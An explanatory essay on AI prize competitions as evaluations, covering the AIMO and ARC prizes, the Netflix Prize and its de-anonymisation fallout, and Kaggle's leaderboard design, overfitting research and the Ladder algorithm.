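# Prize competitions as tests of AI, from the Netflix Prize and Kaggle to the ARC Prize

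## How a prize competition tests an AI system

A prize competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest in which an organiser publishes a task and a way of scoring it, then pays the teams whose programs score best, or the first team to score high enough. Such contests have covered film recommendations, protein biology, software repair and olympiad mathematics. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define a competition as a task with an objective scoring function on which independent teams make parallel attempts within a fixed period. All of them work or have worked for Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that hosts many of these contests, so they have a stake in the claim their title makes. Their definition is still a good one. The parallel attempts matter because teams that face the same unseen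 questions at the same time cannot have learned the answers from an earlier team's results.

### One entry from task to payment

In early 2025 seven employees of the chip maker NVIDIA entered the second round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a series of contests in which programs solve competition mathematics. They won, and NVIDIA's blog post about the win, *Math Test?*, describes most stages of the entry.

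The organisers began by setting 50 problems at the level of a national olympiad as the task and the number solved as the metric. Every answer was a whole number, so a program could mark it without subjective judgement.

Language models learn from huge quantities of internet text, which may include any problem that has ever been online, along with its solution. Researchers call this contamination. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test sets. For the AIMO contests, an international team of mathematicians therefore wrote new problems. Other organisers guard against contamination by collecting predictions before the answers are known. In CAFA 5, a 2023 contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the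 predictions months later against newly published findings.

Leakage, an older danger, occurs when contest data includes information that gives away the answer but would not be available in real use. A copy of Kaggle's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives the example of a dataset for predicting prostate cancer in which one column recorded whether the patient had had prostate surgery. The resulting model predicted very well on that data but was useless for new patients.

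The organisers also split the hidden problems into two sets of 50. Each evening the NVIDIA team submitted a version of its system, and five hours later it learned the score on the first set. Scores on that set make up the public leaderboard, a ranking everyone can see during a contest. Scores on the second set make up the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until entries close and decides who wins. Kaggle also limits submissions, typically to about five a day, which slows attempts to work out the hidden answers by trial and error.

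The team submitted a program. In the older kind of contest, entrants download the test questions, work out predictions on their own machines and upload a file of answers. In a code competition, the organiser runs each entrant's program on questions that the entrant never sees. DrivenData, another contest platform, prefers code competitions because when its staff had to rebuild a winner's software after the deadline to check the result, the debugging usually took several days and often longer.

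Running the code also lets the organiser set a compute budget, meaning the hardware and running time that an entry may use. This prevents the richest team from outspending the rest and makes efficiency a large part of the contest. The NVIDIA team had five hours for all 50 problems and four L4 chips, which are modest by data-centre standards. The team started from an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and trained it further on millions of solutions written by two larger models. The finished system could attempt a problem up to twelve times and submit the most common answer, a technique called majority voting, but it could stop early once four attempts agreed. Storing the parameters at lower precision made the system 1.5 times as fast, and a method of drafting text ahead sped it up by a further factor of 1.8. Neither technique is specific to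 mathematics, but the added speed allowed more attempts at each problem within the five hours.

The machine that ran the program had no internet connection. Running offline stops a program from sending the hidden problems to its owner or getting help from a person or a larger model elsewhere. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating any test as leaked once its questions have been sent over a network.

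The offline rule has the side effect of excluding most frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, because they run on their developers' servers, which an offline program cannot reach. The 2025 rules of the ARC Prize (2025), a contest built on visual puzzles, list GPT and Claude among the excluded systems. Entrants instead build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and these can be large. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto four L4 chips for a twelve-hour run, partly by deleting pieces of the network and storing other pieces at three bits per number.

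When the AIMO round closed, the NVIDIA team had not improved its public score for several days. Its system solved 34 of 50 problems on the private set, more than on the public set, and the team finished ahead of over 2,200 others.

Organisers check the winners before paying them. Kaggle keeps its private ranking provisional while its staff look for broken rules, according to a handbook published by Packt. Many organisers also pay winners only if they publish their method, so that outsiders can rerun it and perhaps catch what the staff missed. The AIMO Prize (2024) required code, methodology, data and model parameters from the winners of its first round. In 2025, ARC Prize went further and required teams to release their solutions before learning their private scores, so that no team could decide to keep its method secret after seeing its result.

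### Why there are two hidden sets

Suppose an entrant's system solves, on average, 40% of problems of a certain kind. On a set of 50 it will average 20, but its score will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5. Over twenty days the entrant submits a hundred slightly different versions, none really better than the others, and keeps the one that scores highest. If luck affects each version's score independently, the best score will be about 29. This apparently huge improvement is entirely noise, so the chosen version will score only about 20 on 50 fresh problems.

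Statisticians call the general problem adaptive overfitting. The private set protects against it because entrants get no feedback from that set until it is too late to use it. Kaggle entrants must also choose a few versions, usually two, for the final ranking before the private scores appear.

In large Kaggle contests, public rankings are a remarkably good guide to private ones, according to research from 2019 that deeply surprised Sculley and colleagues. But the third AIMO round used a small set of 50 problems, and *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago 2026), a talk by one of the entrants, describes a big reshuffle between the two leaderboards. Programs received the problems one at a time in random order and had to ration their time without knowing what was coming, so the same program could do well on one run and badly on the next. Many teams had access to an erratic system because the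 best-scoring publicly shared program was one. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit such a system, about four of them will reach 45 out of 50, and a steadier system with a higher average has almost no chance of beating all four.

A second hidden set guards against an entrant picking the luckiest of a hundred scores, but not against the luck involved when an organiser ranks thousands of teams and pays the ones at the top. As a remedy, Nakago proposes changing the test to show each program all the problems at the start.

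### Prizes for the best entry and prizes for passing a mark

A progress prize goes to the best entries of a round, however good or bad they are. A grand prize usually means one that the organiser pays only if an entry passes a threshold set in advance.

The first AIMO round, in 2024, offered money both for rank and for reaching a set score. From a pool of $1.048 million, the AIMO Prize set aside $253,952 for the top five teams on the private leaderboard, subject to minimum standards. The remainder would go to the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and private leaderboards, and would roll over if nobody did. Numina placed first among 1,161 teams and won $131,072, according to ANP's press release *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Nakago reports that two rounds later, still nobody had reached 47. The AIMO Prize also offers a separate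 $5 million for the first AI model to match a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad in an approved contest.

First place in a competition shows only that a system beat the other entries. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize took the top progress prize by solving about 24% of the private puzzles, well short of the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Passing a fixed threshold is evidence of the level a system has reached, regardless of who else competed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark in 2026.

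Organisers do not use prize names consistently. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the "Grand Prize" is $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria, while the prize for reaching 85% is called the "Bonus Prize". A headline about a team winning a grand prize may therefore refer to its written account rather than its score.

### How a competition differs from an ordinary benchmark

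A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Usually, a developer runs its own model on the benchmark and publishes the score. The developer picks the settings, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that feeds the model tasks, stores its notes and runs its tools. It can also choose not to publish a bad result.

These choices can change a score greatly without any dishonesty. OpenAI openly describes an example in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI ran the games again with a harness that let the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, and the score tripled. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had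 got past the first. It is fair to argue that a test measures a model's ability poorly if the model keeps losing its earlier reasoning. But the tripled score is not comparable with a rival's score from the official harness, because the two models took different tests.

As a middle course, the organiser can test frontier models itself, outside the contest. ARC Prize does this with a "semi-private" set of puzzles and keeps a more closely guarded set for competition entries. Because the semi-private puzzles pass through the developers' servers, ARC Prize makes developers agree to retain nothing, but it concedes that some leakage may still happen over time. For ARC-AGI-3, it may test a model twice, once with a standard harness and once with features that the developer designed, and it reports the results separately. The two scores can differ widely. By Faisal's account, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2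 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the developer-designed features.

Such tests also cost far more than competition entries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. An entry in the 2025 competition, which used an earlier set of puzzles, got about $50 worth of computing.

Competitions that keep their questions secret are harder to repeat than public benchmarks. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on next year's model, but a contest's questions are fresh only once. Sculley and colleagues accept this and say that, if forced to choose, the field should prefer a robust result to a reproducible one. That seems right for finding out whether a system can handle problems it has never met. But it makes progress harder to measure from one year to the next, because each round has new questions and often new hardware.

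### Seven institutions

Organisers have combined these parts in different ways. Netflix, then a DVD-rental company, ran the Netflix Prize from 2006 to 2009 and paid $1 million for predictions of customers' film ratings that were 10% more accurate than its own. Kaggle opened in 2010 as a site where companies could post similar problems for anyone to attempt, and Google bought it in 2017. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered the Hutter Prize since 2006 for programs that compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia further than the previous record. Research conferences have held their own challenges since at least 1997, when the first KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, took place. Some recent ones give every team the same training data, hardware or time.

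The other three date from the era of large language models. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the AIMO Prize in November 2023 and opened the first round in April 2024. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, launched the Konwinski Prize in December 2024 for programs that fix real software faults. The organisers collect these faults only after entries close. The ARC Prize began in 2024, when François Chollet and Mike Knoop offered prize money for solving a set of visual puzzles that Chollet had designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

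Each of these contests scores a particular system under particular rules. NVIDIA, for example, scored 34 out of 50 with a 14-billion-parameter model, a voting scheme and techniques for speeding up the model, running for five hours on four L4 chips without internet access. How much can anyone infer from such a score about AI in general?

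## The Netflix Prize: a million dollars for a 10% gain

The Netflix Prize is a useful first case because Netflix both ran the competition and wanted the better film recommendations it was meant to produce. Netflix paid a team for reaching a precise target and later explained how much of the resulting software it used.

### The task and the target

In its contest rules, Netflix (2006) required a 10% improvement over Cinematch, its own recommendation software. The contest opened on 2 October 2006. Entrants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. A table with a row for every customer and a column for every film would have 8.5 billion cells, and almost 99% of them would be empty.

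Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings. Entrants saw the customer's number, the film and the date for each one, and had to predict the star rating. Netflix randomly split these ratings into a "quiz" half, used for the public leaderboard, and a "test" half, used to decide the prize. Entrants did not know which half a rating was in. Netflix at first let each team submit once a week, then soon allowed once a day.

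Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 3 stars for three films that a customer rated 4, 2 and 5, its errors are 0, 1 and 2 stars. The squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, so the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Three errors of one star would have the same average size but an RMSE of 1. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so when a rating is uncertain, the best prediction is near the middle.

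Cinematch, Netflix's own software, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test half, and the rules set the target 10% lower, at 0.8572. The required improvement was less than a tenth of a star, but it was hard to achieve. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, report that predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an RMSE of 1.054 on the quiz half, where Cinematch scored 0.9514. So Cinematch was only about 10% better than a method that ignored personal taste, and the prize required a further gain of roughly the same size.

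Netflix also offered a $50,000 progress prize each year for beating the previous best by at least 1%. To collect any prize money, a team had to show the judges its code and let Netflix both use the method and publish a description of it.

### Matrix factorisation

Recommendation software had mostly relied on neighbours, meaning people whose past ratings resemble the user's. To guess what Joe would think of a film, it looked at what his neighbours thought of it. The contest popularised a different method, matrix factorization. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, who all belonged to the team that eventually won, explain it with an example about Joe and *Titanic* in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009).

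The method begins with averages. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people. The first estimate of Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

Next comes Joe's particular taste. The program describes every film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and every customer by a list of the same length. A film's numbers record how much of each quality it has, and a customer's numbers record how much that person likes each quality. To extend the example with invented figures, say *Titanic* has 0.8 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, while Joe has −1 for romance and 0.4 for spectacle. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which lowers the estimate to 3.3 stars. In general:

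predicted rating = overall average + film's deviation + customer's deviation + (film's factors · customer's factors)

The program learns factors such as romance from the ratings alone. It starts with arbitrary numbers for each film and customer, then goes through the known ratings one at a time, predicting each one and adjusting that film's and customer's numbers slightly to reduce the error. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from inferring too much about someone who has rated only five films. With 50 factors, the program has to learn roughly 25 million numbers to fill in a table of 8.5 billion cells, so it has to find patterns that many customers share.

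Some of the patterns are easy to recognise afterwards. In the Netflix data, Koren and his co-authors found that the most important factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second factor separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones.

Brandyn Webb, an independent contestant who used the name Simon Funk, published a simple version of the method in December 2006. It scored 0.8914 on the quiz half, 6.3% better than Cinematch. Other teams built on it by adding information about which films a customer had chosen to rate, since people do not pick films at random, and by accounting for changes in tastes and rating habits over time. Rating patterns on some accounts seemed to change from one day to the next, perhaps because of a mood or because several people in a household shared the account.

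### Blending hundreds of models

None of these models reached the 10% target alone. The leading teams combined many models, which is called blending or ensembling. This works because different models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each have an RMSE of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average of their predictions has an RMSE of 0.90 × √((1 + 0.9)/2), or about 0.877. If their errors were identical, averaging would not lower the RMSE.

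*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how the winning team combined its models' predictions. Netflix had marked 1.4 million of the known ratings as statistically similar to the hidden ones. The team trained each model on the other known ratings and used it to predict these 1.4 million. It then used regression to find the weights that made the combined prediction as accurate as possible. Finally, it retrained each model on all the known ratings, predicted the hidden ones and combined those predictions using these weights.

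Over time the team switched from simple weighted sums to neural networks for blending its models' predictions, and later combined several blends into one. From late 2008 it trained each new model until the whole blend stopped improving, even if the model's own accuracy had begun to fall.

For the last stage, the team used the leaderboard itself to set the weights. Regression needs to know how closely each model's predictions track the true ratings, and the true ratings were secret. But if x is a prediction and y the true rating, then

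Σxy = ½ [Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)²]

The team knew its own predictions, had a good estimate of the spread of the hidden ratings, and could calculate the last term from the RMSE Netflix reported for each submission. It could therefore fit hundreds of weights to ratings it had never seen.

This could lead to adaptive overfitting, which worried Töscher and colleagues. They estimated that fitting 800 weights would make the quiz score look about 0.0007 better than it should, and they reduced the effect by shrinking the weights towards zero. The winning entry was 10.09% better than Cinematch on the quiz half and 10.06% better on the test half. The difference was tiny because each half contained 1.4 million ratings. The AIMO Prize's 50-problem sets are too small to give the same protection.

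The gains shrank quickly over the three winning entries. Töscher and Jahrer (2008) give the error for the second year, when their team worked with the previous winner.

| Prize | Winning team | RMSE on quiz half | Gain over Cinematch | Models blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress prize, 2007 | BellKor | 0.8712 | 8.43% | 107 |
| Progress prize, 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 0.8616 | 9.44% | over 100 |
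| Grand prize, 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 10.09% | about 800 |

More than four-fifths of the final gain came in the first year. The second year added one percentage point, and the rest of the contest added about two-thirds of a point, which took several hundred more models.

### Twenty minutes

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, passed 10% on the quiz half on 26 June 2009. The rules then gave everyone else 30 days to respond, and many of them merged into a team called The Ensemble.

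The future winners submitted their last entry on 26 July, 24 minutes before the deadline, and The Ensemble followed twenty minutes later. The Ensemble led the public leaderboard with an error of 0.8553 against 0.8554, but both teams scored 0.8567 on the test half. Under the rules, scores were rounded to four decimal places and ties went to the earlier entry, which won the whole $1 million.

The winners were also ahead by a hundred-thousandth of a star on the unrounded scores, which Feuerverger and colleagues give as 0.856704 and 0.856714. That difference is too small to show that the winning method was better, and the order was reversed on the quiz half. Averaging the two teams' predictions gave a gain of 10.19%, more than either team had achieved alone.

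### Was the gain worth having?

Because the test half was large and secret, the winning program almost certainly predicted these ratings about 10% better than the version of Cinematch in the contest. But Netflix trained that version on the released ratings alone. Feuerverger and his co-authors report that the live system also used other data, which made it substantially more accurate. The contest therefore did not measure how much the winner would have improved the actual service.

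The improvement was also uneven. *Napoleon Dynamite*, a comedy that people tend to love or hate, was notorious among contestants for being hard to predict. In *Netflix Prize*, Slee (2009) calculated the winning predictions' error for every film. The RMSE for *Napoleon Dynamite* was 1.19, the worst of any film with more than 50,000 ratings and no better than a contestant had managed earlier in the competition.

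Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, was delighted anyway. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports his estimate that the winning approach ought to make recommendations twice as good. Netflix's engineers reached a less exciting conclusion. *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012), a post on the company's technology blog, explains that Netflix had put two algorithms from the first year's winning entry into its live system: matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together. The engineers had to adapt them to handle billions of ratings instead of 100 million, and to take account of new ratings as they arrived. A simple blend of the two had an RMSE of about 0.88, roughly three-quarters of the way from Cinematch to the target.

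Netflix never put the final blend of hundreds of models into service. Its engineers tested some of the new methods, but FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes them as writing that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Two models had supplied most of the gain, and Netflix would have had to maintain hundreds more to get the rest.

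By then, streaming had also changed the company's main task to showing each customer the right titles in the right order. Customers who ordered DVDs by post chose something to watch days later, and their star ratings were the main evidence of whether they had chosen well. Streaming customers choose something to watch immediately, and Netflix can see what they play and when they stop watching. Amatriain and Basilico reported that 75% of what people watched came from some kind of recommendation.

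Predicted ratings help with that, but they are only one input. Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations* describes a graph from the second part of the engineers' post, in which ratings combined with other improvements raised ranking quality more than 200% above a baseline. That figure can't be compared with the contest's 10%, which is on a different scale. Still, RMSE was an imperfect measure of good recommendations, because it counts an error on a film that Netflix would never suggest to a customer as heavily as an error on the film at the top of the list.

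### What lasted

There is a good case for judging the prize by its effect on research rather than by Netflix's use of the code. It gave thousands of people the same dataset, which was orders of magnitude larger than the field's earlier public datasets, and scored their work the same way. It also required the winners to explain their methods. Töscher and his co-authors credit the prize with encouraging open discussion of ideas on the contest forum and at conferences.

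Matrix factorisation is the best evidence for this view. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, call it a first choice for recommendation software, a field that neighbour-based methods used to dominate. They helped win the prize with it, so they are not neutral. But Feuerverger and his co-authors, statisticians outside the winning team, also considered it arguably the most effective single method in their review of the field. Netflix was still using it in 2012.

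The method predated the contest, and researchers had applied a related technique to recommendations by 2000. The contest showed that a simple form of the method worked extremely well on a huge table with many missing entries, and then led many people to improve it in public. Blending also predated the contest, which gave a striking demonstration of its power. Feuerverger and his co-authors add that good predictions usually need only a few well-chosen models.

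I would therefore judge the contest separately from its 10% target. Most of the useful work came early, in methods that one person could explain and others could reuse. In the last stretch to 10%, teams mainly learned how to combine enormous numbers of models, which was a sensible way to win $1 million but much less practical for running a website.

### The customers in the data

Netflix had replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. It assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find themselves in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this assurance was wrong.

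Their attack starts with a few facts about a person, such as films they mentioned to a colleague. A program compares these facts with every record in the dataset, giving more weight to obscure films because fewer people have rated them. It declares a match only if the best record scores well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, the attack could identify 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Even without dates, it could identify 84% from eight films outside the 500 most popular, again with two of the eight wrong.

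Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried it on real people, using public reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Among a few dozen users, they found two whose reviews matched a Netflix record far too closely for coincidence. One of these records contained ratings of political and religious films that the person had not reviewed publicly. They present this as a proof of concept, since the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could match to a Netflix record, and they had no independent confirmation of the matches.

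Altering the data more heavily would have given some protection, but it would also have damaged the patterns that contestants needed. The researchers checked the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. The underlying weakness is that several facts can identify a person together even if none does so alone, an idea that Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace back at least 60 years in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*.

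The attack threatened the contest as well as privacy. Anyone who identified a customer and obtained that person's full ratings would have some of the hidden answers. The 2008 paper estimates that doing this for about 1% of customers would improve a team's score by about 1%. Because RMSE squares the errors first, the true gain would be nearer half that, which was still a lot late in the contest. The requirement to hand over working code would have made such cheating hard to hide.

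On the day it awarded the prize, Netflix (2009) announced a sequel, with two payments of $500,000 for predicting the tastes of people who rarely rated films. It planned to release a new dataset that included customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. The company again promised that nobody could connect the data with a specific member, although the re-identification study had come out more than a year and a half earlier.

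In December 2009 four Netflix customers sued, alleging that releasing the original data had broken a federal law on video rental privacy. The Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns. Netflix cancelled the sequel on 12 March 2010 and settled the lawsuit a week later, so no court ruled on the claims. Netflix could do little about the first dataset, which more than 48,000 teams had already downloaded.

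## Kaggle: from data-science contests to testing frontier models

Netflix had to find contestants, write rules and build a scoring system for a single contest. Kaggle, which Anthony Goldbloom founded in Australia in 2010, does this for any organisation with a prediction problem. The host supplies the data and usually the prize money, and anyone who accepts the rules can enter. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the usual mix of students who want practice, scientists with expertise to apply and companies with data problems to solve.

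Most entrants will never win money, and Sculley and colleagues observe that status and recognition often motivate them more. Kaggle awards medals to provide that recognition. In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold, the rest of the top 100 get silver and the rest of the top 200 get bronze. Entrants also talk to each other on Kaggle's forums, where the median contest in its main "featured" category drew 1,400 messages in a year that Sculley and colleagues examined.

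In Kaggle's original format, entrants uploaded predictions for a published set of mixed public and private questions. They could study the questions for as long as they liked and use as much computing power as they could afford. Around the time Google bought Kaggle in 2017, it began to hold code competitions, which later suited language models well because the questions stay hidden. The AIMO and ARC contests on Kaggle both use this format.

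In either format, how much can entrants learn about the hidden answers from their public scores?

### Getting a good score from random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a trick that inflates a public score far more than making many submissions and keeping the luckiest. It works even for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the entrant submits files of random guesses. Each file gets about 2,000 answers right, with a standard deviation of 32. The entrant discards every file that scores below half. The rest average about 2,025 right answers, so each has roughly a 50.6% chance of being right on any question. The entrant then takes a majority vote among the remaining files on each question.

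One file's advantage of 0.6 percentage points is almost worthless. But the files' errors are independent, so a vote among 200 of them cancels out much of the noise and leaves more of the advantage. If k is the number of random files submitted and n the number of public questions, the false gain is approximately

0.22 × √(k/n)

as long as the gain is fairly small. Blum and Hardt prove the square-root growth, and the 0.22 comes from approximating the vote with a normal distribution. For 4,000 public questions, the expected public scores are:

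| Random files submitted | Luckiest single file | Majority vote of the better files |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the false gain from voting but hardly raises the score of the luckiest one. The majority vote is still right only half the time on the private questions, because the public scores contain no information about those answers.

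Submitting 400 files at five a day would take 80 days. Someone with ten accounts could do it in eight, which is one reason contests usually forbid multiple accounts.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, only shows a new score if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin:

1. The organiser chooses a minimum step, such as one percentage point.
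2. When a submission arrives, the algorithm compares its error on the public questions with the best error shown so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than the step, the algorithm shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

An entrant with an error of 20% who submits a version with 19.4% will still see 20%, while a version with 18.7% will appear as 19%. Someone submitting random guesses will mostly see the same number, and so can't tell which files scored slightly better by chance.

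The Ladder comes with a guarantee that holds for any strategy, however devious. With high probability, the difference between the error shown and the true error of the entrant's best submission is at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so a cheat gains very little from making four times as many. The proof counts the possible feedback. With a step of one percentage point, the displayed error can fall only about a hundred times, however many files the entrant submits. This limits the number of sequences of feedback an entrant could see, and therefore the number of submissions those sequences could lead to. A large enough test set will give accurate scores for all of these possible submissions at once.

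"Large enough" is a demanding condition. For 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the expression above comes to about 15 percentage points, more than any false gain in the table, even before multiplying by the constant. The guarantee also covers only one account at a time. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

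The Ladder algorithm did better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They adapted an attack that uses random guesses to work better against the Ladder, then ran it on 4,000 public labels. The false gain was no larger than the gain expected from the luckiest single file.

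They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This is reassuring about the Ladder, but it also means the ordinary leaderboard had done little harm. Most of the top ten were too close to separate anyway. On the private data, only two of the nine runners-up on the public leaderboard were significantly worse than the leader, after correction for multiple comparisons.

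Under the Ladder, honest entrants get no confirmation of small but real improvements. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often people overfit to ordinary leaderboards.

### What happened in 120 real contests

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues wrote in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle contests frequently showed significant overfitting to the public test set. Five years later, Hardt helped check this against far more data and reached a different conclusion.

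*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores of every submission to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants were overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off.

This almost never happened. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, private scores rose closely with public ones. One of these contests received 35,247 submissions. In most of the 34, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. The other 86 contests used different scoring rules and showed a similar pattern, although the data did not allow such precise tests.

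Five accuracy contests had larger gaps, and each had an obvious problem with its test data:

- In a contest on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers had not split the public and private questions at random.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
- The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items.

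Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of mild overfitting among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy contests. In one, which asked entrants to predict insurance purchases, public scores were about one percentage point higher than private ones. They also calculated how often gaps of each size would arise by chance. Large gaps were more common than that, especially in the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if entrants were slowly adapting to the public questions. But with 200,000 test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and these gaps were too small to change the contests' overall conclusions.

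Reusing a test set causes much less overfitting in practice than theory suggests. One possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that most people use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their best one. If so, they are more or less applying the Ladder's rule themselves. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that questions with many possible answers may also help. Evidence from outside Kaggle also suggests that overfitting is limited. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), models lost 11–14% accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a famous image-recognition test, but mainly because the new images differed from the old ones.

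Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting submissions makes results more reliable at all, but their data cannot settle this. Kaggle restricts submissions and awards prizes based on private scores, so its entrants have little opportunity or reason to overfit. The study also left out regression problems, in which entrants predict a quantity, as in the Netflix Prize.

Its practical advice is to use at least 10,000 test items. Many contests for language models, including the AIMO Prize, use far fewer because good new questions are expensive to write.

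### Are competitions the gold standard?

Building on the 2019 study, Sculley and his co-authors argue that if overfitting was not the main danger, researchers should worry more about leakage.

They argue that the purpose of testing has changed. A traditional test set resembles the training data, so a good score means that the model will handle similar data. People expect a generative model to also cope with problems unlike anything it has seen. Testing this ability requires new problems, so a fixed public benchmark starts to lose its value on the day it is published.

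The paper considers several ways around this. Some organisations keep their questions private, but they still have to trust the developers whose models they test. Others replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench does every week, but often take them from recent web pages that a model may have seen. LM Arena asks the public to vote on anonymous answers, which provides a steady supply of new questions but little control over their quality. An offline competition avoids these weaknesses by giving thousands of systems the same new problems at once, and the organiser can write different ones for the next contest.

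This is a convincing case for competitions as a defence against leakage. The paper also acknowledges how often this defence fails, and describes Kaggle contests in which details as trivial as file timestamps gave away the answers.

They have less evidence that competition scores predict performance in real use, and they list this link as a subject for further research. Their best evidence is OpenVaccine, a contest to predict how quickly the RNA in vaccines breaks down. Entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks, and the hosts confirmed that the methods also worked on much longer molecules. But the Netflix Prize shows that a winning method can be accurate and still not be worth using.

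They discuss the objection that a deadline shuts out good ideas that arrive late. They reply that when Kaggle combines the top entries, the result is hardly better than the best single entry, so the teams must have extracted nearly everything useful from the data. That inference is too strong, because teams that read the same forum and build on the same shared code may all miss the same thing.

The offline rule is a bigger difficulty because it excludes the frontier models whose weaknesses people most want to know about. An offline contest provides excellent evidence of what teams can achieve with open-weight models and a fixed compute budget, but only indirect evidence about a larger model that wasn't entered. The paper's ties to Kaggle and Google don't make its argument wrong, but "gold standard" is a generous description of a method that can't test the best models from Google or any other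 company.

### Game Arena and Kaggle Benchmarks

In August 2025 Kaggle and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched Game Arena, another way to test frontier models. Its first event was a chess tournament among eight general-purpose language models from leading laboratories. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, it was a knockout with matches of up to four games, in which the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament.

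Games avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and access. The rules of chess have been public for centuries, and a model may have memorised thousands of openings, but the opponent's moves soon lead most games to a position that nobody has played before. The organiser can therefore send every move to a developer's servers without spoiling the next game.

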